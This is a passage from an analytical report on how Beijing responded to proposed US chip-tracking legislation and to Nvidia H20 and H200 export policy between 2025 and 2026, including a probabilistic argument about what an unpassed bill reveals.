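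Trade diplomacy could explain the timing of some decisions. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before a planned visit by President Trump. But China banned the RTX 5090D V2 while Trump was visiting in May with Huang in his delegation. The leverage explanation is hard to disprove because its supporters could call the approvals goodwill and the ban pressure. Evidence that Chinese negotiators had asked for something in return would make the explanation much stronger.

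### When the bill advanced

No Chinese restriction is known to have resulted directly from the House committee's vote on 26 March 2026. Beijing was already holding back H200 purchases, and the RTX 5090D V2 ban came seven weeks after the vote. Tom's Hardware linked that ban to Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips and did not mention the tracking bill.

In July Beijing eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 chips while the Chip Security Act advanced in the US Senate. News came on 8 July that China would allow some H200s, and on 14 July that Senate negotiators would add the Act to the defence bill. Also on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing could still have reversed its decision after the Senate news, but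 the first deliveries went ahead in August.

The Chinese embassy protested against the defence bill, as Chow reported, but no purchasing restriction is known to have accompanied the complaint.

It is too early to tell whether Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December 2026 changed Beijing's policy. No Chinese response affecting chip purchases was publicly known by 5 December, but Beijing may be waiting for the final text.

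Beijing reacted much faster when Washington restricted access to chips. On 16 November, under a rule about remote access to American computing power, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called this "economic coercion" the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A summit between Xi Jinping and Trump was only days away, as Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) points out.

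Chinese companies had already been rushing to secure Nvidia computing capacity because they expected tighter limits on remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). They and their government appear to worry more about losing Nvidia's chips than about being tracked through them. The comparison is imperfect because the November measure was a rule while the Chip Security Act was still a bill, and because chips in foreign data centres pose less danger to China's own infrastructure.

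### Why the summons came in July 2025

The CAC summoned Nvidia 83 days after Cotton introduced his bill. If the bill had made officials fear that someone could track or disable the H20s already in China, they would have had as much reason to act in May as in July. By July, however, Nvidia expected to sell the chip again and had ordered 300,000 more.

This timing supports the industrial explanation. From April to July, the US government kept new H20s out of China, so Beijing had little reason to discourage orders. Once Washington changed its policy, Chinese chipmakers faced renewed competition.

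But other events in the same two and a half weeks, including Lutnick's interview, the publication of the AI Action Plan and the trade talks, could also have influenced the date. Chen thought the summons was probably a political signal to a domestic audience, in response to American moves such as the Action Plan. If so, the US proposals affected when the CAC accused Nvidia and of what, even if officials would have discouraged H20 purchases anyway.

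The explanations also overlap. Lutnick's remark was insulting, but it also described Chinese dependence as the goal of American policy. Even a Chinese official who took no offence would have had reason to favour domestic chips after hearing it.

Fear of American control can also include fear of losing supplies. Rhodium Group describes Beijing's core principle as not leaving the country's security and economic stability at the mercy of its main adversary. Washington cut off H20 sales in April 2025 without needing any secret function in the chip, and it could do so again. On 28 July, senior Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick about their "grave concerns" over the resumed sales, according to Fortune (2025). Buying Chinese chips protects a company from both a remote shutdown and an export ban, so we can't tell from a preference for them which danger officials had in mind.

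American policy clearly influenced Beijing more broadly. Rhodium Group says the export controls that began in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Those controls cut Chinese companies off from products, which no tracking proposal had done.

### Did the bills help Beijing?

Critics of the tracking bills argue that the bills make American chips harder to trust and so help Chinese competitors. The CAC's notice is good evidence for this, because the regulator could quote American politicians who wanted tracking added to the chips. Without the proposals, it would have had to support its suspicions with its own findings. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government relations strategist who works on AI, told Asia Times that the costs would fall on responsible American chipmakers.

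Chinese competitors benefited from the dispute. One Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times predicted that companies using Chinese AI chips would win. When news of the H20 notices broke in August 2025, shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20%, the most its exchange allows in a day.

The counterargument is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway and would have found another justification. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Cambricon's shares also rose by the 20% limit after the September 2024 guidance. There was no Chip Security Act to cite at the time. The whole Chinese stock market was soaring that day after government stimulus, so the share price is weak evidence. The guidance itself and the energy rules are much stronger evidence.

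This reply is convincing about Beijing's aims but less so about how well Beijing achieved them. Companies bought more H20s in early 2025 despite the NDRC's advice about energy. After the security accusation and the notices that August, Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on the chip. A manager who might ignore advice about energy would hesitate to ignore a warning about national security. The proposals may therefore have made an existing policy more effective, but their contribution is hard to measure because Chinese chips had also improved and more agencies had joined the campaign.

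Dropping the bill would not have removed the problem for Nvidia. Chinese officials could still have cited the AI Action Plan or American research on controls inside chips. They could also have accused Nvidia without citing any Americans, as state media did when describing ways to hide a backdoor.

### What an unpassed bill can show

A bill to require tracking says almost nothing about whether existing chips already have it. In probability terms, an official should multiply the odds of a secret tracker by this ratio:

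chance of such a bill if there is a secret tracker ÷ chance of such a bill if there isn't

If lawmakers don't know about a secret tracker, they are equally likely to propose the bill either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the official learns nothing from it. If some of them do know, they have less reason to propose it, and the ratio falls below 1. Suppose the official starts with a 5% suspicion (odds of 1 to 19) and thinks a secret tracker would make the bill half as likely. The odds then fall to 1 to 38, or about 2.6%.

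Supporters' statements about the technology are better evidence than the bill, because they concern what Nvidia could do with chips it has already sold. Some IT experts told Asia Times in 2025 that Nvidia could locate chips using its existing management software, though that did not mean it was doing so.

The bill is much better evidence about future chips. A company that bought Nvidia hardware in July 2025 might use it for five years and plan to buy compatible chips later, so it had to consider what American law might require in 2028. Most bills in Congress fail, but this one had bipartisan sponsors, and the administration was interested in the same idea. By December 2026 it was close to becoming law.

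Washington has reasoned similarly about Chinese suppliers. It restricted Huawei's equipment over concerns about backdoors, and American officials often cited a Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence agencies. That law was already in force, which makes it stronger evidence than a bill. But the United States can hardly object in principle when Beijing judges a supplier by what the supplier's government might demand.

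Neither the original bill nor the committee text Rehman quotes would require Nvidia to update the software on an H20 that stayed with its Chinese owner. But Nvidia might find it easier to release one firmware version for everyone, so a Chinese owner could reasonably worry that a later update would include a location check. The owner could refuse the update or first test it on a few isolated machines, but either choice would delay security fixes.

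The CAC's notice demanded that Nvidia explain the risks in H20s it had already sold, but the bill was not evidence about those chips. The CAC would have had a stronger case if it had asked how Nvidia would handle a future American order to add tracking, and whether Chinese customers could refuse the update. Chen's sources described a similar concern about what Washington might do one day.
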